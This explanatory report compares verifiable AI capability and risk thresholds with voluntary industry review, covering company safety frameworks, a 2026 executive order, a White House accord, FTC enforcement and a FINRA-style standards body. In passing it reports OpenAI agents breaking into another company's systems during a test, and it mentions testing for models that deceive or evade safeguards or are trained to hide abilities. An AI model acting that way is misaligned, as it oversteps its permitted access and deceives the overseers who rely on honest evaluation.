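# Verifiable risk thresholds for dangerous AI capabilities versus voluntary industry review

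## What capability thresholds and voluntary review are

In AI governance, a capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a model's developer must put specified safeguards in place. Examples include the ability to complete a network attack without human help and the ability to help a novice make a known biological weapon. The thresholds apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. So far, the companies that build these models have mostly written the thresholds themselves, and companies and governments disagree about whether that should continue. Some rely on developers to test their own models and voluntarily submit them to outside review, while others want limits that outsiders can check and a public authority can enforce.

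A company might be three weeks from releasing a new model when its testers find that the model can carry out a cyberattack from the first foothold to the last step without guidance. They ran the test on a cyber range, a simulated computer network where they can stage and score attacks safely. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes one such range, a corporate network with a 32-step attack. Nobody has been harmed, but someone must now decide whether the company should release the model as planned, restrict it to vetted customers, add safeguards and test again, or stop work on it.

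OpenAI faced a decision of this kind in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) reported that, based on internal tests and expert assessments, the company "cannot rule out" critical cyber capability in a forthcoming model, Astra. Critical is the higher of two levels in OpenAI's own rules. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed the model at that level, explaining that with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems. OpenAI then prepared a release with stronger safeguards. The company had written the threshold, run the tests and made the finding itself. It also decides on safeguards internally. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a Safety Advisory Group within the company recommends safeguards, the company's leadership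 accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the result.

### Ability, risk and compute

OpenAI's rule is a capability threshold, which applies once the model can do a certain thing, however few people get to use it. A risk threshold is a stated limit on the probability and size of harm, whatever capability causes it. A compute threshold is a stated amount of computation used in training. A model can cross one of these thresholds without crossing another.

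To see how ability and risk come apart it helps to have the arithmetic. Anterola and colleagues calculate expected harm, for each route of attack, as

E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds and h the harm per success. The harm to charge to an AI model is the difference between this product with the model and without it, summed over all routes.

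In a made-up example, criminals make 10,000 attempts a year along one route, 2 per cent succeed, and each success costs $1 million, for a total of $200 million a year. A new model, open to the public, lets them make 30,000 attempts and raises the success rate to 5 per cent. The total is now $1.5 billion, of which the model has added $1.3 billion. Anterola and colleagues then multiply the added harm by an exposure factor for the release condition, meaning how the company makes the model available. Public access through the company's own servers counts as 1, and vetted access counts as less. Downloadable weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can count as more, because users can copy them, retrain them and remove the safety layers. If vetted access has a factor of 0.1, the added harm falls to $130 million. With a risk limit of $1 billion a year, the model therefore exceeds the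 limit on public release but stays well under it with vetted customers, while it meets a capability threshold of "completes the network attack unaided" in both cases. A weaker model can fail on the cyber range, and so stay below the capability threshold, but still exceed the risk limit because it writes passable fraud emails to millions of people.

A model can cross a capability threshold without crossing a compute threshold. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company decided in 2024 to run a comprehensive assessment after every fourfold rise in "effective compute", which is training computation adjusted for more efficient algorithms, or after six months of accumulated improvements made after training. The six-month rule covers models that become more capable with little extra computation. For example, a company can teach a finished model to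 reason at greater length and get a much better result on the cyber range for little extra training; OpenAI remarked in 2025 that advances in reasoning were having this effect. In Anthropic's scheme, crossing the compute threshold triggered a test but no safeguards, and that seems to be about as much as a compute figure can justify.

Few company policies set complete risk thresholds. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but attaches no probability to the definition. It requires its safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, set the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, so OpenAI's threshold for economic damage is more than a hundred times higher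 than theirs.

### Measurable, verifiable, enforceable, binding

Arguments about thresholds often conflate four properties. A threshold is measurable if some procedure produces a result that can be compared with it. It is verifiable if someone outside the developer can establish whether a model has crossed it. It is enforceable if an authority can impose consequences for ignoring it, and binding if the developer has a duty to respect it and cannot cancel that duty on its own.

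Any of these can be present without the others. A statute that creates a duty but gives no agency the power to inspect or fine is binding but unenforceable. A government that denies contracts to companies that ignore a voluntary standard imposes consequences even though the companies have no duty to comply. A law that bans "unreasonably dangerous" models, backed by a large fine, may be binding and enforceable even though nobody can say what to measure.

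According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which draws on reporting by TechCrunch, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits late in 2026 on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. They favour basing these limits on perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, combined with other tests. Perplexity is a number, so one can set a limit on it, but OpenAI's published values come from its internal code and third parties cannot verify them. The proposal is not binding and leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and that the score does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning.

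The thresholds that companies already use have a different weakness, which is that it is often unclear in advance what result would count as crossing them. Anthropic stopped relying on prespecified tests in 2024, reasoning that they may miss new dangers or trigger warnings too early. It writes in its current policy that it cannot yet give highly specific detail on which evaluations will be decisive. That fairly describes the science, but it leaves outsiders with little to check the company's answer against. Roughly once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to review whether it followed its main procedures, but the review does not assess whether its conclusions were right.

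### Uplift and its baseline

Many thresholds rest on uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the other tools available. Measuring uplift requires deciding which other tools count. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI's baseline is unlimited access to the tools of 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic's baseline is a world where the best AI models are those of 2023. For cyber attacks, Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI, while OpenAI's thresholds, as Anterola and colleagues classify them, specify no baseline.

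An old, fixed baseline has the advantage of not drifting. If each company compared its new model with whatever its rivals had already released, every release would add only a little, but many small additions could carry the whole industry past a level that no single release had crossed. The moving comparison also has some merit, because a company that withholds an ability anyone can download elsewhere protects few people. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses this argument in judging whether the risk left after safeguards is acceptable, reasoning that if similar public models have few protections, Google's own release probably adds little. But the acceptable level of risk then depends on the least careful competitor.

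### Safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments

Companies set out their thresholds in published policies called safety frameworks, which cover the capabilities they test for and what they do when those capabilities appear. Anthropic first published its framework in September 2023 and describes the principle behind it as an "if-then" commitment, under which it must apply stricter safeguards against misuse and theft if a model exceeds a certain level of ability. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, compared twelve such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. All twelve had provisions on accountability, nine had capability thresholds, and eight had conditions under which the company would halt development.

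OpenAI's framework is fairly typical. It starts with a threat model, which describes how an ability would lead to severe harm. OpenAI tracks an ability only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, impossible with earlier tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It then sets two thresholds, High and Critical. At High, safeguards against misuse must be in place before release. At Critical, they must also be in place during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate. Google adds an alert threshold below its critical levels, because a model might otherwise pass a critical level between full assessments.

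The frameworks also respond to an international pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Companies agreed to set out thresholds at which severe risks from a model, unless adequately mitigated, would be "deemed intolerable". All the frontier companies have adopted the commitments, according to Anterola and colleagues. Although this clause calls for risk thresholds, the companies have mostly set capability thresholds. The clause also doesn't name an outside judge to decide which risks are intolerable or which mitigations are adequate.

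### What the three companies' thresholds cover

Anterola and colleagues compared the thresholds of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in July 2026, but some of the versions they used are no longer current. Anthropic's version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. Google's version 3.1, dated April, added "tracked" levels for significant but less than severe harm, which cover biological and chemical risk but not cyber risk. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI is rewriting its framework after its agents broke into another company's systems during a test. The table uses OpenAI's April 2025 wording, under which it announced the finding on Astra. For Google's cyber level, it uses the September 2025 wording.

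CB-1 and CB-2 are short labels for the two chemical and biological thresholds that Anthropic's policy calls non-novel and novel weapons production.

| Threshold | Cyber | Biological and chemical | Turns on |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Model removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks: it runs whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Model gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat | Ability |
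| OpenAI, Critical | Model finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems with no human involved, or plans and executes novel attacks from a general goal | Model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole production of a biological threat through connected equipment | Ability |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | None since version 3.0 (February 2026) | Model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, weapons with catastrophic potential | Ability, for weapons above a certain scale of harm |
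| Anthropic, CB-2 | None since version 3.0 | Model stands in for a scarce world-class specialist, so that a well-funded team could develop and use a new weapon with effects like those of COVID-19 or worse | Ability, for weapons above a certain scale of harm |
| Google DeepMind, critical level | Model gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Model could, without safeguards, heighten the risk of severe harm by helping someone prepare or carry out an attack | Harm |

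OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds for biological weapons are fairly similar. OpenAI's High and Anthropic's CB-1 both concern people with modest training and weapons that already exist, though CB-1 also requires that the model help with using the weapon and that the weapon could do catastrophic damage. Anthropic's CB-2 has changed most recently. Until May 2026 it concerned help to moderately resourced teams with expert backing; now the model has to replace a specialist of a kind that numbers perhaps in the hundreds worldwide. Anthropic calls this a clarification, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. That may be accurate, but a model that greatly speeds up a moderately resourced team without replacing the specialist would seem to fit the old description better than the new one.

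The companies set different thresholds for cyber capabilities. Anterola and colleagues judge that OpenAI's High level and Google's level describe roughly the same harm. A model can still meet OpenAI's level without meeting Google's. A model that can automate the discovery of flaws reaches High for that ability alone, while Google's wording also requires an argument that attackers would use it to add severe harm. Neither Google nor Anthropic has an equivalent of OpenAI's Critical level. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy listed destructive cyber attacks as a possible danger but left the threshold for later, and version 3.0 dropped the category. Anthropic still tests for the ability, but its policy doesn't require it to act on any result.

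The three companies' rules therefore treat the model on the cyber range differently. Under OpenAI's rules it is probably at High, if the company considers the simulated network reasonably well defended. Under Google's the answer depends on an estimate of harm, and Anthropic's have no cyber threshold. Even within one company's rules, words like "meaningful", "significantly" and "severe scale" are open to interpretation. Sometimes the tests are inconclusive, as with Astra in early August; thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, notes that Google likewise could not rule out various thresholds for its newest model. As a remedy, Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum threshold with one shared measuring procedure for all developers, who may adopt stricter thresholds.

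### Voluntary review

Voluntary review is testing or inspection of a model that its developer may decline without legal penalty. Voluntary review and capability thresholds can each exist without the other. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* reported that when Google introduced the model in September 2026, it at first limited access to trusted cyber defenders and said it was taking part in the US government's voluntary process for giving officials access to models before release.

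A deeper form of voluntary review places the reviewers inside the company. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would assess its safeguards, its monitoring systems and its models' alignment, meaning whether they behave as their developers intend. The arrangement has protocols for a secure on-site workplace, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. These subjects are all separate from the question of whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.

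Anthropic's own policy requires outside review on narrower terms. A risk report must get a full external review only if it covers models that can automate AI research to a set degree and its public version omits important information, though a trust that helps oversee the company can request a review at other times. Reviewers see a nearly complete text and may publish criticism. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, still decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to release the model. If their case relies heavily on the risks that competitors already pose, the board and the trust must also approve the report.

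## The case for voluntary review by industry

People who favour voluntary review can accept that frontier models may be dangerous and that someone should test them. They argue that developers know their own models best, and that models' abilities change faster than officials can rewrite rules. They add that fixed rules burden small and open-source developers more than large companies. They expect government licensing to cause delay and the largest companies to gain influence over whoever issues the licences. They also point out that a public promise is enforceable without a new law, because consumer protection law already forbids companies to deceive their customers.

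The US government based two schemes on this view in 2026: an executive order on cyber testing in June and an accord with six companies in September. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has defended the accord, though with some doubts.

### What developers know

A developer holds the model's weights, the records of its training, versions of it without safeguards and the logs of internal tests. An outsider who tests the public version has much less evidence. If the model refuses to write attack code, the outsider can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or a safeguard blocked the request. A company may also volunteer more information to a reviewer who has no power to punish it.

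However, the developer, which knows the most about a model, also has the most to lose from an unwelcome finding. Test results are often ambiguous, as OpenAI's were for Astra in early August, and a company weeks from a launch has reason to interpret them favourably. OpenAI did eventually place Astra at its highest level, which supports the defenders of voluntary review, but this is one finding by one company. Their better argument is that outsiders can check a developer's interpretation without compulsion, provided the developer gives them access. The June order is meant to arrange this for cyber capabilities.

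### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026) on 2 June. The Federal Register has the official text, and AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, has an unofficial copy, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 covers frontier models in only a few paragraphs. Trump gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for advanced cyber capabilities and design a voluntary framework for working with developers.

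A developer can start the process while a model is still under development by asking the government whether it qualifies as a "covered frontier model". Officials assess the model on the classified benchmark and compare the result with a threshold they also set. The director of the NSA decides whether to designate the model, after consulting the national cyber director, the head of CISA and others. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can choose those partners together with the government. The government's access comes with protections for confidentiality, security and intellectual property.

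People often summarize this as 30 days before public release, as Goryachev does in *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (2026). The policy's text counts the days back from the release to trusted partners, which may come earlier. If a company gave a model to partners on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, officials could have it from 1 September, two months before the public. Because 30 days is a maximum, they could also get it only one day before the partners.

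The partners matter because the order is partly meant to get software flaws fixed. A model that can find unknown flaws in hospital software is useful to the hospital if the hospital gets the model before attackers do. Another section of the order sets up a clearinghouse through which agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can find such flaws and distribute patches.

The order partly addresses the worry about self-interest, because the NSA's director, not the company, decides whether a model counts as covered. But the decision doesn't require the developer to do anything, including delaying the release, adding safeguards or handing over the model. Section 3(c) also bars officials from using the section to create a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for developing or releasing models. That clause restricts only the use of this section, and Congress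 could still pass a licensing law. The order has no equivalent benchmark for biological or chemical capabilities.

The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called the order voluntary in form but stressed how much it sets up, including benchmarks run by the NSA and a review window managed by the government. This might worry opponents of licensing, because a later Congress could make the same system compulsory with a fairly short statute. Still, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order, according to Newsday. So did Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, although he complained that the administration was having to rebuild what it had hastily dismantled in its first year. His complaint illustrates a weakness of relying on an executive order, since a president can revoke one as easily as issue it.

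### Speed

The companies' own policies are good evidence that fixed wording soon becomes outdated. Anthropic reworded its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons in May 2026, and OpenAI began rewriting its whole framework in August. If a legislature had copied either text into law in January, it would have been enforcing a definition that the company had since changed or was about to change. Under the June order, officials can revise the benchmark and the threshold as soon as newer models make them outdated.

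The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned that a classified threshold may limit transparency and let the government widen or narrow its review without public notice or consultation. Developers therefore have trouble planning around the threshold, although officials may share assessments with them where the officials think it appropriate.

A legislature could also get much of this speed by making the duty to submit a model permanent and letting an agency update the test. Defenders of voluntary review can reply that US agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule, take comments and often defend the result in court, whereas officials had only 60 days to produce the June framework. That speed is a real advantage, but it is a reason to let officials change the test quickly and has little bearing on whether companies should be free to skip it.

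### Delay, capture and small developers

The dispute over delay was about how long before public release developers would submit their models. A draft of the June order would have asked for up to 90 days, and the signed order has 30. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports that industry representatives argued the longer period would slow product releases. For example, a company that releases a major model every three months, and waits the full 90 days each time, would always have a model awaiting release.

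A longer wait prevents harm only if defenders use the time to fix flaws or the company uses it to improve safeguards. In the made-up example in the previous section, a model open to the public added $1.3 billion of expected harm a year. A 90-day delay by itself postpones about $320 million of that harm, and a 30-day delay about $107 million. If the model sits in a queue because the licensing office is short of staff, customers lose the use of it and nobody is safer. Fear of that outcome is a large part of the case against licensing.

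Companies can capture a licensing office because it deals with the same few of them every week and depends on their expertise, and its staff gradually adopt their goals. But companies can also shape a voluntary scheme. According to a consultant cited by PPC Land (2026), Trump was due to sign the 90-day version in late May but held off after objections from the industry and from David Sacks, his former AI adviser. The companies that would undergo the review therefore helped to shorten it by two-thirds before it was introduced.

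The burden on small developers comes mainly from fixed costs. If the staff, tests and audits needed to follow a rule cost $5 million a year, a company with revenue of $50 billion spends 0.01 per cent of it on compliance, while a company with revenue of $50 million spends 10 per cent. Open-source developers would also struggle with a rule that requires them to monitor their models in use. Such a rule makes sense for a model on a company's own servers, but someone who publishes the weights can't see what other people do with their copies.

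A threshold set high enough would exempt most small developers, because their models would never reach it. This answers much of the complaint about cost. It doesn't help a small open-source developer whose model reaches the threshold, but open-source models are also the hardest to recall, and a developer's size is probably not a good reason to exempt one.

The voluntary route may not protect small companies for long either. The Cato Institute observes that they had no part in the talks when the large companies agreed on the September accord, though its terms may eventually govern them. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a polemical blog post, argues that the signatories already do everything the accord calls for, so a law based on it would cost them almost nothing, while newcomers would have to pay for an organisation they do not yet have.

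### The White House accord of September 2026

Trump and six executives, from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" on 29 September. Other executives, including Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, came to the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

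The text runs to about a page, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of it. It has four commitments:

- Each company is to have "robust internal controls" that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls must also ensure that models do not hack into systems or access them in unintended ways.
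- An internal team is to make sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator is to assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
- An independent committee of the board is to oversee the people who run the controls, receive reports from the internal and external auditors, and see that the company fixes what they find.

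The accord covers biological and chemical risks, which the June order leaves out, but unlike the order it has no threshold. Under the accord, a company whose model completes a 32-step network attack unaided, like the one in the previous section, should have a control that detects this ability, a team that confirms the detection works, an auditor who confirms it independently and a board committee that hears about it. Even if all four did their jobs perfectly, the company could still release the model to everyone the next day. The auditor checks only whether the controls do what the company intends.

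The Cato Institute treats this openness as a strength. In its view, a rule that takes effect before any harm has occurred usually prescribes too much, because the people who write it have to guess what will go wrong. Under voluntary review, the company designs its own process and has to show an outside expert that it is sound. The process may reveal a flaw before anyone gets hurt. If someone does get hurt, the records will help a court distinguish recklessness from a risk the company honestly missed.

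The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and acknowledged that it may one day make sense to turn the four steps into law. Eastland (2026) writes in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that the accord "carries no legal weight", though Trump called it "morally binding". Several of the companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had already promised to use independent evaluators, so the accord added little to their existing commitments. But because six competitors signed the same four commitments, readers can now compare each company against a common list.

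### Choosing an auditor, and leaving

Each company picks its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. An auditor who hopes for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient, and a company that expects a harsh report can hire someone else. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, raised the fair question of who audits the auditors, though she has an interest in the answer because her firm sells accredited AI assurance services.

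Cato defends voluntary review by arguing that government-licensed auditors would bring back the usual problems of licensing. Recent politics gives this argument some support. Eastland reports that administration officials had distrusted the groups best suited to review frontier models because of their ties to effective altruism, whose supporters generally favour slowing AI development. If the government had appointed the auditors, it might well have excluded the most capable ones.

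Financial auditing suggests a compromise, however. Companies listed on US stock exchanges choose their auditors too, but federal law gives that choice to an independent committee of the board, and the auditors must register with an oversight board that inspects their work. Under the accord, a board committee oversees the auditor and receives its reports, but the description of the committee's duties doesn't mention hiring or dismissing the auditor. Nobody is assigned to inspect the auditor's work.

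A company can also leave the accord or never join. Cato relies on the courts to deal with a new frontier developer that ignores it. Courts decide negligence cases by whether the defendant took reasonable care, and common industry practice is evidence of what that means. If most developers come to follow the accord, a company outside it could struggle to justify that choice after an accident. Cato concedes that this would take time to work out in court. It also requires an accident that someone can trace to the company, so a case over a biological weapon would come only after the harm was done.

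### Broken promises and the Federal Trade Commission

Cato and others look to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, to hold companies accountable before any accident happens. The commission enforces a statute that bans deceptive practices in commerce, and since the late 1990s it has applied the ban to privacy policies, including those that no law required companies to publish. Breaking a published promise about how customers' data will be treated can count as deceiving them. Breaking a safety promise could count as deception in the same way.

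Under a policy statement that the commission issued in 1983, it has to establish three things:

1. The company made a statement, left something out or did something that was likely to mislead.
2. It was likely to mislead customers who were acting reasonably in the circumstances.
3. It was material, meaning likely to affect what customers choose to buy or how they use it.

The commission doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money.

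Suppose a signatory's website promises business customers that an outside auditor checks its controls before every release, and the company then releases a model no auditor has looked at. The case against the company would be fairly strong, because the promise is specific, the company broke it, a customer could reasonably have believed it, and the commission presumes that express claims are material. A case over a promise of "robust" controls would be much weaker because, as Cato points out, nobody has settled who decides whether controls are robust.

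The accord's wording is also ambiguous. It lists the four layers as things companies "should" implement, which sounds like advice, but near the end the signatories write that each of them is "committed to doing this". The commission would presumably rely on the second phrase. It would still have to show that the commitment mattered to customers, which would be easier if the company had repeated it in its marketing.

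The penalties are also limited. When the commission first catches a company in a deception of this kind, it can usually obtain an order that forbids a repeat and sometimes requires years of outside assessments. The order binds the company from the start, but large fines generally come later, if the company violates it. Facebook settled charges over its privacy promises in 2011 and paid $5 billion for violating the resulting order eight years later, which would be a long delay in AI.

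The commission can at least compel evidence while it investigates. AI Central reports that on 30 September the commission disclosed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over their disclosure and containment practices, with plans to demand documents and executives' testimony. The investigation began weeks before the companies signed the accord, so it does not test the accord's promises, but it does suggest that the commission is willing to look into this industry. The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has also described the laboratories' safety campaign as a moat against competitors, and it is hard to guess how eagerly he would enforce promises he sees that way.

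Even an eager commission could do little about a company that promised nothing, or one that openly withdrew its promise before changing its conduct. Deception law applies when a company's conduct differs from what it tells its customers, so a company can avoid violating it by promising less. The accord sets no limits on official sanctions, however, and Cato worries that the government could go further than the commission can by using tools such as export controls, as it did with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.

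### Both schemes in December 2026

Officials finished the June order's framework by its deadline at the start of August. Stanciuc (2026) reported on 4 August, in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, that talks on the next steps had begun. According to Goryachev, the White House went through the text with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 3 and 4 August. It did not publish the text. On 9 September, a coalition including the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote to Trump urging him to release it, but it appears to remain unpublished. Google said in September that it was taking part with its newest model, so the framework is in use. Because the benchmark is classified and the framework is confidential, outsiders cannot easily learn how many models the NSA has designated or what happened to them.

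The accord gained some administrative structure in the autumn. The White House's AI task force adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). On 3 December, its members met representatives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX. The White House's list names SpaceX where the accord named xAI.

They agreed on the first dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for implementing its controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance. Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that a company faces no penalty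 for missing any of these dates. The order is also odd, because the deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the deadline for setting minimum standards for the controls they will examine.

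## The case for a standards body that starts voluntary and becomes compulsory

A voluntary scheme can also be the first stage of a compulsory one. Demis Hassabis proposed this in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* on 14 July 2026, when he was chief executive of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. He wants the United States to create a standards body that at first tests frontier models only with their developers' consent. Later, a model would have to pass the tests before anyone could deploy it in the US market. He models the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory organization for American brokerage firms. A self-regulatory organization is a private body, usually funded by an industry, that makes and enforces rules for that industry under government oversight.

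### The steps of the proposal

1. The body picks a set of benchmarks and a threshold on them. A model that reaches the threshold counts as "Frontier-class", whatever country it comes from and whether or not its weights are public. Models below the threshold are exempt.
2. Developers of frontier models voluntarily give the body each new model up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests the model for dangerous cyber and biological abilities, and for signs that it deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. Federal agencies and the US national laboratories help with tests that bear on national security.
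4. The body updates the tests, perhaps quarterly to start with, and replaces those that have become too easy to tell models apart.
5. It first develops tests in consultation with the laboratories. As its staff gain expertise, it writes its own held-out tests, which it keeps from developers so that they cannot train models to pass them.
6. Once the procedure has proved "effective and robust", passing it becomes a condition of deployment in the United States.

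The first step uses benchmarks only to sort models, and much depends on which benchmarks the body picks. An AI system that designs proteins may do badly on tests of general ability and so escape review, even if it can design a toxin. The body could prevent this by including biological benchmarks in the first step, but Hassabis doesn't go into that much detail.

The 30 days in Hassabis's proposal are a maximum, as in the June executive order. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) describes the period as "at least 30 days", which would be a much stronger rule. Hassabis also wants the body to be able to coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories if the dangers become serious enough.

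### What Hassabis copies from FINRA

FINRA writes rules for brokerage firms, inspects the firms and punishes those that break the rules. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, oversees it. FINRA's most severe penalty is expulsion, which usually stops a firm from trading securities for the public because federal law requires nearly every firm that does so to be a member.

Hassabis also told Axios that independent members should hold a majority on the board (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*).

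| Feature | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Fees from the firms it regulates | Mostly industry money; no formula for sharing the cost |
| Board | Public members outnumber industry members | Independent majority, with industry, government and open-source members |
| Oversight | The SEC approves its rules and can overturn its penalties | Federal oversight, but he names no agency |
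| Who must take part | Nearly all brokerage firms, by law | Nobody at first; later, anyone who deploys a frontier model in the US |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | None at first; later, exclusion of a model that fails |

The proposal copies FINRA's funding and the general structure of its board and oversight, but does not settle what smaller penalties the new body could impose. If a laboratory submitted a model late or withheld the logs of a worrying internal test, the body might need such penalties. FINRA could fine a broker for something comparable. A body that could only keep a model off the market would probably hesitate to do so over a late submission.

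FINRA's record suggests that formal powers may not be enough. Kahn quotes Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, who thinks its fines are too low and that some large firms find it cheaper to pay one occasionally than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk brokers as "restricted". SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms in securities cases, found that FINRA labelled no firms in the first year, although SLCG's analysis of public records pointed to at least 13 that deserved it. SLCG's clients have an interest in such findings, but Senator Elizabeth Warren has similarly complained that FINRA favours the firms that fund it.

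FINRA's history also offers a precedent for starting with voluntary membership. Its predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, registered with the SEC in 1939, and firms could choose whether to join. Most had a strong commercial reason to do so, because members could give each other discounts that they denied to outsiders. Congress did not make membership compulsory until 1983. Hassabis offers laboratories the prestige of the "frontier" label, which seems a weaker incentive than a discount, and he presumably hopes the change to a compulsory system will take much less time.

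### Why the test should come before the duty

A bad test does more damage once it is compulsory. A test that is too strict keeps safe models off the market, and one that is too lax lets a company cite official approval for a dangerous model. During a voluntary phase, the body can find these faults while companies are still free to disregard a wrong result. It can also recruit staff and learn whether 30 days is long enough to test a model properly.

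Starting with a voluntary body also has a political advantage. The Trump administration has repeatedly said it does not want to license AI, and Kahn thinks it is most likely to approve a body that sits at some distance from government, starts with volunteers and costs taxpayers little. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who usually opposes technology regulation, said the idea had merit. However, a company could release a dangerous model during the voluntary phase, and nobody knows how long that phase would last.

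### What would trigger compulsion

Hassabis doesn't define "effective and robust". A reasonable definition would require the tests to catch most dangerous models, pass most safe ones, and give similar results when another team repeats them. The first condition is the hardest to establish because dangerous models are rare.

Suppose the body reviews 20 models in a year and two of them have a dangerous ability. A test that detects such abilities only 70 per cent of the time would still have a 49 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.7) of catching both, so a perfect record after one year would be little evidence that the test is reliable. To be 95 per cent confident that the test catches at least nine in ten dangerous models, the body would need to see it catch about 29 in a row, which would take more than 14 years at two a year.

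The body could speed this up by asking laboratories to prepare models with known dangerous abilities, including some trained to hide them, and checking whether its testers find those abilities. But these artificial cases may be easier to detect than real ones. The models submitted during a voluntary phase are also likely to be a skewed sample, because a laboratory can withhold the model that worries it most.

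Hassabis also doesn't say who would declare the tests ready. The body's board would know the tests best, but a private organization has no authority of its own to keep a product off the US market. According to Kahn, the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organizations and oversee them. Congress wrote that authority for securities, so it would probably have to pass a new law for AI. Courts may also require a public agency to make the final decision. In 2024, a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage firm, Alpine Securities, until the SEC had reviewed the expulsion.

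Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and scientific director of the safety nonprofit LawZero, criticized the plan for being voluntary. Kahn quotes him as understanding the pragmatic case for it but wanting "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system. A roadmap could include a default date, for example by making the tests compulsory 18 months after the body opens unless its federal overseer publishes a finding that they are unfit. A company that wanted a delay would then have to argue for it in public. Under Hassabis's wording, it only has to keep doubting the tests, and the science is unsettled enough that it will always find grounds for doubt.

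### Why the companies might accept it

The companies that fund the body have some reasons to want a compulsory test. In June 2026, the government froze Anthropic's most powerful models, Mythos and Fable, with an export-control order, and Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure, Axios reports. OpenAI agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted, hoping to avoid the same treatment. A test with published rules and a deadline could easily be less burdensome for these companies than such improvised restrictions. Making the test compulsory would also subject their rivals to the delay that volunteers already accept.

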